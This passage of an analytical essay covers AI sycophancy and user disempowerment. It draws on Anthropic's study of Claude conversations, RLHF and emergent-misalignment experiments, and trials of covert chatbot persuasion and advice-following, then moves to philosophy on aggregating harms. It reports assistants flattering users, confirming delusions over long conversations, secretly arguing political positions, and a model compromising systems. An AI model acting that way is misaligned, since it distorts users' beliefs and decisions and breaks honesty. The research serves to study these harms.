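The closest equivalent to Rose and Day's data for an AI assistant comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgments that weren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or act against their values (action distortion).

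One model first screened out conversations to which the question hardly applied, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. For reality distortion, letting a mistaken statistic pass counts as mild, and endorsing a questionable belief as moderate. Severe cases include confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

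Anthropic's summary of the research gives approximate rates for each level. A user's vulnerability, such as being in acute distress, doesn't count as disempowerment.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

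Action distortion was the most common of the three kinds at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level. It had about 53 moderate cases for every severe one, while reality distortion had about five. A team that watched only moderate cases would have worked on action distortion first and might have neglected the kind with the largest number of severe cases. The levels have different definitions for each kind, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support for estimating the severe rate from the milder ones.

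A conversation can have severe potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. They found signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not tell the assistant.

When users appeared more vulnerable, their conversations more often showed disempowerment potential and signs that the potential had become real. The formula with b describes this pattern, which gives some support to targeting. But the vulnerability ratings have only four levels, and the researchers inferred them from the same conversations they checked for disempowerment. Estimating b from these ratings would require an independent measure of each user's state and of what happened to the user later.

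### Why one week can't show that the levels move together

Rose and Day could compare 52 averages with 52 counts of extreme cases, but a single week of conversations with Claude gives only one overall rate for each level. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the published rates combine all the models.

Comparing topics within the week wouldn't solve the problem. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. Mild cases may well follow the same pattern. But people ask more painful questions about breakups than about databases, and that would raise the rates of mild, moderate and severe cases together even if no change to the model could.

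A second week of conversations with a different model could help show whether severe reality distortion belongs to the same distribution as milder cases or has a separate cause. About 2.2% of conversations are at least mild, and about 1 in 1,300 are severe. If all cases follow one normal distribution, the mild threshold is about two standard deviations above the mean and the severe threshold about 3.2 above it. Raising the mean by 0.2 standard deviations would then increase the share of conversations that are at least mild by nearly 60% and almost double the severe rate, to about 1 in 670. If severe cases have a separate cause, the overall share would still rise, but the severe rate would stay near 1 in 1,300. To tell the difference, researchers would need similar users asking about similar things in both weeks.

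Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Yet among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Severe cases may have become more common even as ordinary behavior improved, but the mix of rated conversations may also have changed. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they may have started to bring more personal problems to Claude. Models that make fewer basic mistakes also get fewer complaints about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Anthropic can't separate these explanations.

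The severe cases offer some support for Rose's argument. Reality distortion most commonly came from flattering agreement with something the user already believed, and most of these conversations escalated. In one group, Claude confirmed users' claims of persecution across 30 to 50 or more exchanges. A small change in how often a model agrees can make such long runs much more common. If a model agrees with a false belief 80% of the time, and each reply is independent, it will agree 30 times in a row in about one conversation in 810. At 82%, it will do so in about one in 385, so two more agreements per 100 replies roughly double the number of unbroken runs. Real replies aren't independent, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, and one disagreement may not bring a user back to reality. Still, a small shift in replies could plausibly cause a large shift in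 conversations this way.

### Approval ratings and the effect of training

Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than the baseline, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had acted on borrowed judgments or scripts, but it stayed high when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it.

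Training on the ratings can move both the average and the tail. In the usual idealized model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. If sycophancy scores start out normally distributed and reward rises linearly with sycophancy, the scores stay normally distributed with the same spread but a higher mean. The algebra is the same as for locating the cases among vulnerable users. Under these assumptions, the whole distribution shifts, as Rose supposed.

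But judges might like mild flattery and dislike gross flattery. The reward would then level off or fall as flattery became extreme, and training would narrow the spread while raising the mean. If the mean rises by 0.2 SD and the spread narrows by 10%, the same number of replies fall beyond the original two-SD threshold as before, but 62% fewer fall beyond the original four-SD threshold.

The key question is therefore whether people stop approving of replies before they become dangerous. Anthropic's ratings suggest that many do not. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that developers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general condition: sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highly rewarded replies that the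 assistant could already produce before it was trained on those rewards. This explains how the average rises, but to predict what happens to the tail, a developer would have to look separately at the rewards for the most extreme replies.

### Experiments that change one trait and find others changed

Several recent experiments suggest that training can change more of a model's behavior than its developers intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a realistic case in which a new model picked up sycophancy from the older "teacher" models used to produce its training data, even though the data seemed unrelated to agreeing with users. The new model was trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies and doesn't need a separate reward model.

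The same paper groups this finding with similarly surprising experiments from 2025. In the best known, which showed "emergent misalignment", models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes emergent misalignment to a general character that the model acquires in training and later prompts can activate. If mild and severe failures both come from such a character, a developer who improved it would reduce both.

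*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) looked for the patterns inside models behind different kinds of sycophancy, such as unearned praise and giving way when a user objects. All the kinds shared one dominant direction in the model's internal activity, so researchers could increase or reduce sycophancy by adjusting that direction alone. But each kind also had its own features that a single adjustment didn't affect. Reducing sycophancy in general might therefore leave part of a particular kind in place, possibly including the replies a developer most wants to prevent.

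These results make it more plausible that ordinary and severe failures share causes, but they don't give a tail ratio. Emergent misalignment came from training on plainly bad examples, whereas an ordinary update might move a trait by a tenth of a standard deviation. A large change may have effects that a small one lacks. There seems to be no published experiment that moves a trait in small, measured steps and counts rare severe failures at each step.

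For failures like the break-in at Hugging Face, the setting in which a model works may matter much more than its average behavior. Running the model from that incident with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its rate of compromising systems more than a hundredfold. A moderate shift in a normal distribution would change the rate that much only at thresholds so extreme that the normal curve is a poor guide.

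### Data that would settle the matter

The most direct test would be to train five versions of one model with slightly different average levels of sycophancy, say from 0.4 SD below the original to 0.4 SD above. All five would then answer the same long conversations many times. Researchers would publish the average, the spread, and the number of replies beyond several thresholds. If a 0.2 SD shift multiplied replies beyond three standard deviations by about 1.9 and the spread stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the normal model. A factor near 1.2 at every threshold would suggest an exponential tail, and no change would suggest that the extreme replies have a separate cause. The scoring method in *Character as a Latent Variable* would suit this test because it rates how strongly a reply shows a trait from 0 to 100, rather than just pass or fail.

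The same five versions should also carry out tasks with access to files and websites, where they could bypass a restriction or delete something important. If the least and most agreeable versions failed in these ways equally often, developers would know that adjusting agreeableness wouldn't prevent such failures.

A study closer to Rose and Day's would compare many existing models. Researchers could ask everyday questions of the 77 model versions that Transluce tested on simulated crises, measure each version's average sycophancy, and see how well that average predicts how often the version reinforces a delusion. They would have to account for other changes between versions, because developers often improve several things at once and a newer model may do better on both measures for unrelated reasons.

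Companies could test the link in real use by keeping a random tenth of users on the old version for a month. They could then compare the rates of mild, moderate and severe conversations in the two groups without worrying that the users or their problems had changed. The rates would have to come from everyone in each group, since people who click a rating button differ from those who don't.

A company choosing between changing the average and protecting vulnerable users would also need to know what happened to people after their conversations. With consent, researchers could measure users' vulnerability at the start, follow them for several months and count serious harms such as hospital admissions or large financial losses. They could estimate b from the rise in harm from one level of vulnerability to the next, and compare users of the old and new versions to see how far the update had moved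 their risk.

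## Whether small effects on users last and add up

Testers can score a reply in seconds, but finding out whether it changed the reader takes weeks and requires their cooperation. Researchers have now run several such experiments. The results vary widely, depending on how soon people were questioned and whether they had chosen the topic themselves.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Even one conversation can change how people judge their own behavior. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, which would put the models at about 87%.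 The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge quarrels, using only posts whose writers had been judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, which either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with people who got critical ones.

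| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on the scales. Making the reply warmer or telling participants that an AI had written it did not significantly change the effect on either rating. Participants also thought the sycophantic replies were better and were 13% more willing to return. Claude's users similarly tended to approve of replies that could distort their judgment.

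The researchers measured these intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether participants later apologized to anyone. The closest they came to measuring behavior was having participants write letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of participants who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

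The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a separate study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the choice of comparison matters a good deal.

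An ordinary update changes far less than either experiment did. Suppose it turns one critical reply in 100 into an endorsement. If the live-chat result holds, users with a quarrel will feel more in the right by about 0.01 points on average, because one user in 100 moves by a full point and the other 99 get the same sort of reply as before. A full point might be enough to stop someone from apologizing, whereas a hundred people who each moved by 0.01 points would probably all behave as before. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether an update had a real effect on a few people or a negligible one on everybody.

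### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments discussed a quarrel because researchers had asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people mostly choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

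Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Much of the difference arose because the subject seldom came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 SD on people who had received at least one of the intended arguments because of the experiment. A passing remark is presumably less persuasive than a whole conversation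 on the subject.

Repetition made no visible difference either. Participants in the top third for openings in earlier conversations received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those in the bottom third. The top third's opinions shifted no more than the bottom third's, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. However, the groups differed by only about one conversation over eight weeks, so this is a weak test of repetition.

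This trial's results apply only partly to sycophancy. Covert persuasion was limited because the chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income. That limit would matter much less for sycophancy, because a chatbot can be too agreeable whenever a user expresses an opinion or describes a plan. Sycophancy also pushes in a different direction, toward what the user already thinks. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI argued for or against participants' views. Opposing arguments reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, while supporting arguments had no detectable effect. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made political views more extreme. It is not clear why the two results differ.

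### Wellbeing after weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of repeated exposure to sycophancy. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic group was 0.20 SD less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

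But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by those people. The researchers also chose topics in which users might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so sycophancy had more chances to do harm than in an average chat. The effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties or unusual trust in AI, which fits the view that a model's disposition affects ordinary users as well as vulnerable ones.

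Warmth is another disposition that every user encounters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to create five versions that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. People who had the relationship-seeking versions became more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked at a moderate strength of relationship-seeking and was lower at the highest.

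The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimate 0 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). That is reassuring for an individual but leaves some room for harm across a population. If each SD of vulnerability multiplies a person's risk by 2.7, a shift of 0.02 SD would add about 2% to the number of people harmed. Kirk and colleagues also estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would come to want the AI more while liking it less. They treat this pattern in survey answers as an early sign of dependency, but it is not a diagnosis.

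Studies of heavier or longer use have found worse outcomes but are harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk, and there was no group without a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, about a year apart. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people but can't be sure how they were doing.

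### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists disagree about how seriously to take effects as small as 0.03 or 0.2 SD. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that their colleagues dismiss such effects too readily. They cite the psychologist Robert Abelson's calculation that a baseball player's batting skill has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat. A typical major league player bats about 550 times in a season, so skill makes a large difference to the season's results, and teams pay millions of dollars more for better hitters.

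They apply the same reasoning to social life. If being agreeable has a correlation of 0.05 with the success of any one encounter, a student who has 20 encounters a day will have 550 in less than a month. A small effect can also matter when it reaches many people once, as when 30 million people see a slightly more persuasive advertisement. The 0.20 SD drop in social satisfaction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, which on their scale is small for a single event but potentially important later. The covert persuasion result corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.02.

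Götz and colleagues went further in *Small Effects*, drawing an analogy with genetics, where a trait usually depends on many genes that each contribute very little. If complex behavior also has many causes, most true effects in psychology will be small, and journals that insist on large effects will mainly publish exaggerated estimates.

Primbs and colleagues (2022) replied that the comparison with genetics was misleading and worried that the argument could become a "blanket justification" for treating any small effect as important. They thought anyone claiming that a small effect has large consequences should offer evidence, or at least reasoning that could be proved wrong. In another reply, *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari and colleagues showed that this worry was realistic. Of 48 citations of Götz and colleagues' paper, 31 were used to justify the importance of some effect,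 and none of the citing articles considered arguments against the importance of the effect they had observed. Anvari and colleagues asked researchers to examine what might shrink an effect outside the laboratory as well as what might enlarge it.

The critics' demand is reasonable, and Funder and Ozer partly anticipate it by acknowledging that responses to a repeated stimulus can level off, stop or reverse. Baseball suits their argument unusually well because a run stays on the scoreboard. A user's decision to resign may be similarly permanent, but a passing mood isn't. Multiplying a small effect by a billion users, or by 52 weeks, is therefore justified only after asking what happens to the effect from one week to the next.

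### The same weekly effect with and without fading

Suppose an assistant's agreeableness raises the average user's confidence in some mistaken belief by 0.01 SD every week. If nothing fades, the total after n weeks is 0.01 × n. If a fraction k of the accumulated effect survives from each week to the next, the total is

0.01 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k),

which can never exceed 0.01 / (1 − k), however long the person uses the assistant.

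A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough value for k. Before the main trial, they asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them an overly favorable view of social media. Attitudes moved by 0.168 SD, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD. If the effect faded at a steady rate, k is about 0.84, so 16% of the remaining effect disappears each week and half is gone in about four weeks. The last column in this table assumes instead that a fifth of each week's effect is permanent and the rest fades at that rate.

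| Time | Nothing fades | 16% fades each week | A fifth is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.04 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 8 weeks | 0.08 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 1 year | 0.52 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.16 SD |
| 5 years | 2.60 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.57 SD |

After eight weeks, the three columns are too close together to distinguish in most trials, but after five years they differ enormously. The first column's five-year figure is hardly believable, because it would make the average user more confident in the belief than 99.5% of people were at the start. Either of the other two columns could be right, and the difference between them is whether a slight weekly influence remains trivial or becomes a large change in what people believe. The social media results are too imprecise to show which is right. Both measurements had standard errors of about 0.04 SD, so they are compatible with no fading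 at all and also with much faster fading. If only 5% faded each week, the total would level off at 0.20 SD.

How quickly the effect fades also determines how much of it a developer can undo. If the developer withdraws the update after a year, the 0.06 SD effect in the second column halves within about four weeks, but the full 0.52 SD effect in the first column remains.

Actions are often closer to the first column than opinions are. If the same update led one extra user in 10 million each week to leave a job they would have done better to keep, then with 1.2 billion users, that would be 120 people a week and 6,240 a year. Restoring the old weights would prevent further cases but would not give anyone their job back. Some of those people would find better work, so the harm to each may still shrink over time, but the rate would depend on the labor market rather than on how quickly they forgot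 a conversation.

There is some evidence that people act on an assistant's advice even when its effect on their feelings disappears. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported having followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Immediately after the conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower in the group that had discussed personal problems than in the hobbies group, but this difference had gone by the follow-up.

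A survey of mood at that point would have suggested that the conversations had no lasting effect, even though most participants said they had acted on them. The researchers relied on people's own reports of what they did and filtered out harmful replies, so their results show how readily people follow mostly sensible advice. Even so, any claim that companies can easily undo small faults needs to distinguish faults that change moods from faults that change decisions.

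### Habituation and resistance

Habituation differs from fading in that it reduces the effect of the next exposure, rather than wearing away the effect of a past one. If habituation made each week's influence 10% weaker than the previous week's, the total in the example could never exceed 0.10 SD, even if none of it faded.

Kirk and colleagues found that people got used to some effects but not others. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, however, increased over the month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people's mood after a conversation stayed flat or declined slightly over three weeks, while they increasingly felt that the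 AI understood them. If a developer waits for users to tire of flattery, their reliance on it might grow even as their enjoyment fades.

Other people can also undo an assistant's influence, as when a friend points out that a quarrel was partly the user's fault. Users themselves can recognize a bad argument. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. In the covert persuasion trial, people whose chatbot argued with them were slightly more likely to think it biased and less willing to keep using it.

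Sycophancy may provoke less resistance because people like it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled styles of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In another of their experiments, people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly (by 0.26 SD) that they had already talked the problem through enough, and they expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. If this keeps them from talking to friends and relatives, sycophancy weakens the influence most likely to correct it.

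Later updates can offset earlier ones. Suppose a company releases 12 updates in a year that each shift a disposition by 0.05 SD. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.17 SD, because many of the changes cancel. If all 12 go the same way, it is 0.60 SD. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, so changes in that behavior have not been canceling. The record on sycophancy is more mixed, since OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model more flattering and Anthropic reports a decline across its models.

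### When users move together

Suppose a million people each consult a different adviser before an election, and 1% change their vote as a result. If the changes go in random directions, one side typically gains about 100 more converts than the other. If all million consult the same biased assistant, the side it favors can gain all 10,000. The effect on each voter is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to change who wins. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, though they expect covert persuasion to be even weaker on an issue more contested than basic income.

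An assistant that sides with every user may make people on both sides of a dispute more certain without changing average opinion. This matters most when the two sides are quarreling with each other. Suppose each of two friends has a 50% chance of apologizing first, independently of the other, so that neither apologizes in 25% of quarrels. If one of them consults an assistant that lowers their chance to 45%, 27.5% of quarrels go unrepaired, a tenth more than before. If both do, about 30% go unrepaired, an increase of about a fifth. These numbers are invented, and the 10% drop that Cheng and colleagues measured in people's willingness to repair a conflict needn't mean 10% fewer apologies. But a trial that recruits individuals and asks only about their own intentions would miss the combined effect of both people consulting an assistant.

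### What people would have done instead

A developer deciding whether to release an update should compare it with the version it replaces, but someone who wants to know whether assistants are good for people should compare using one with what those people would have done otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed a user's action 48 percentage points more often than people did. This suggests that replacing a human adviser with an assistant could matter much more than any single update. An update that added one point would be minor by comparison. But the human answers in their main comparisons were written by strangers, who have no friendship to protect. A loyal friend might say much the same thing as an assistant. Many people also wouldn't have asked anyone else. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one else about it.

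In research on loneliness, the measured benefit of an AI companion depends on what it is compared with. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, although the participants who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The same conversations may therefore help a user who would otherwise have watched videos but leave a user who would otherwise have talked to a friend worse off.

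### Counting the benefits

Any rule for adding up small harms must also apply to small benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an app designed to support wellbeing did better than students on a waiting list. The comparison can't separate the effect of the app's advice from the effect of having a daily activity, and Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to an AI about hobbies was about as good for people as talking about their problems. Estimates of benefits measured under artificial conditions should also be lowered, as estimates of harms usually are. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. If harmful persuasion is ten times weaker when nobody arranges the conversation, helpful persuasion may be too.

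A developer who counts brief disappointments as harms should also count brief pleasures as benefits. The relationship-seeking versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, although this advantage shrank with repeated use.

Hearing that they are right may help some users, such as people who apologize too readily or whose partners blame them for everything. Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes did not include such cases. The forum's readers had always judged the participant to be in the wrong, so endorsing the participant could only mislead. Suppose an update makes an assistant endorse users more often, and 60 of every 100 extra endorsements go to people who deserve them. The update then does more harm than good only if an undeserved endorsement does over one and a half times as much harm as a deserved one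 does good. Researchers could estimate the harm and the good by including disputes in which the participant was right and checking several weeks later what each person had done.

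## Whether many small harms can outweigh a few grave ones

Weighing deserved endorsements against undeserved ones means adding up effects on different people, and philosophers disagree about when anyone may do that.

The claim that a slight change across a whole population matters more than a rare disaster could mean two things. One is that the change causes grave harms that nobody can trace to it. The update in the break-even calculation caused about 1,000 deaths a year that nobody could trace to it, each as bad for the victim as a death in a disaster. The other is that trivial harms can add up to something worse than a death, even if nobody is seriously harmed. Someone can believe that 1,000 scattered deaths are worse than 50 in one accident and still deny that any number of mild annoyances could be worse than a single death.

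### Headaches and lives

The claim about trivial harms is the more controversial of the two. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends an extreme form of it, arguing that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to stop a large enough finite number of mild headaches. He addresses consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

His argument goes from headaches to death in small steps. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but hardly anyone thinks that one sprain is worse than headaches for billions of people. So enough headaches outweigh a sprain. Similarly, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on through increasingly severe injuries until enough mutilations outweigh a death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A must be worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B worse than C, it follows that enough headaches are worse than a death.

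A critic could deny one of the steps, most plausibly the last. Norcross replies by asking whether anyone seriously believes that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. A critic could also give up transitivity, as the philosopher Larry Temkin has proposed. In response, Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then every option is worse than one of the others.

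The most fundamental objection to adding up small harms is that no one suffers the total. The writer C. S. Lewis observed that if two people in a room each have a toothache, no one there feels a pain twice as bad. Many philosophers think that adding up harms across people treats them as if they were one person.

Norcross replies that most people already accept deaths in exchange for small benefits to many. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though the main drawback would be inconvenience. The victims include children, pedestrians and people who die from the extra pollution, so the deaths can't all be justified by saying that the victims benefited from driving on fast roads. His example is still less clear than the headaches, because a lower limit would also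 slow ambulances and food deliveries.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses a claim about risk to argue that enough trivial harms can outweigh a death. Most of us would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of dying than have a headache all day, so it seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have the headache. But if five million people run that risk, five of them die on average, which is worse than one death. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. The weakest step is the move from what each person would choose to what is better for the group, and philosophers who write about risk disagree about it.

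### The transmitter room

The best-known thought experiment against adding up trivial harms comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

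His theory, contractualism, explains why. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and people may object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of shocks, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football, so Jones has the strongest complaint. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, written during that year's tournament, Bertram (2006) doubted, perhaps half in jest, that Scanlon's judgment about the case matched common moral convictions.

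Contractualism has more trouble when the harms on both sides are grave. Suppose a lifeguard can reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown, so contractualism seems to imply that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Scanlon answers that numbers can break the tie, because the lone swimmer's complaint balances that of only one of the five, and tossing a coin would treat the other four as if they weren't there.

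But many hard choices aren't ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two examples based on the work of Derek Parfit. In one, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. In the other, a million and one people will all die at 30, and we can give one of them 40 more years or give all of them five more. If we judge by the strongest single complaint, we should spare the one person in the first example and give one person the 40 years in the second.

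A contractualist can reply that a hundred years of agony and a hundred years minus a day are equally objectionable, and then decide by the number of people affected. This reply doesn't help with Blue, because 40 years is plainly a larger stake than five. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now acknowledges serious problems with his formulation and proposes repairs, though he still thinks justifiability to others is central to morality.

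### Harms too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but ends the day in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

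Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. In his view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone.

In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man is attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can never feel the difference between one setting and the next. He keeps accepting until he is in such pain that he would return all $10 million to get back to zero. The case counts against the objection that if one turn makes no difference to how a victim feels, a thousand turns should make none either.

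Norcross argues that the steps can't all be harmless. The man isn't screaming at zero but is screaming at 1,000, so his condition must change somewhere along the way, even if he doesn't notice the change and no one can say exactly where it happens. He might also notice a change by comparing a setting with zero instead of with the setting just below it. Quinn stipulated that the steps were too small for this comparison to reveal a difference. But if the last setting feels worse than zero, it is hard to see how all the earlier ones could feel no worse than zero.

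Parfit's example of the torturers supports the claim about untraceable grave harms, because a contribution can be too small to notice and still be part of something terrible that happens to one person. The example doesn't settle the dispute about headaches, because each victim ends up in severe pain. Someone who would rescue Jones immediately can therefore condemn the torturers just as firmly.

### Counting only claims that are strong enough

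Many people would let one person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden, but not to spare others a very minor harm, however many there are. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends both judgments with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. As Tomlin sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*, people have stronger claims to help the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes against. Under the principle, we should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims.

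Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, decides whether a claim is strong enough to count by asking whether we could sympathize with a person who wanted to put their own claim first. We might sympathize with someone who wanted to avoid being bedridden for life even if a stranger died as a result, but not if they only wanted to avoid a headache.

The principle has a consistency problem, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to keep a leg 20, and a claim to avoid a broken ankle 3. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side.

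- Saving six legs (a total of 120) beats preventing one death (100).
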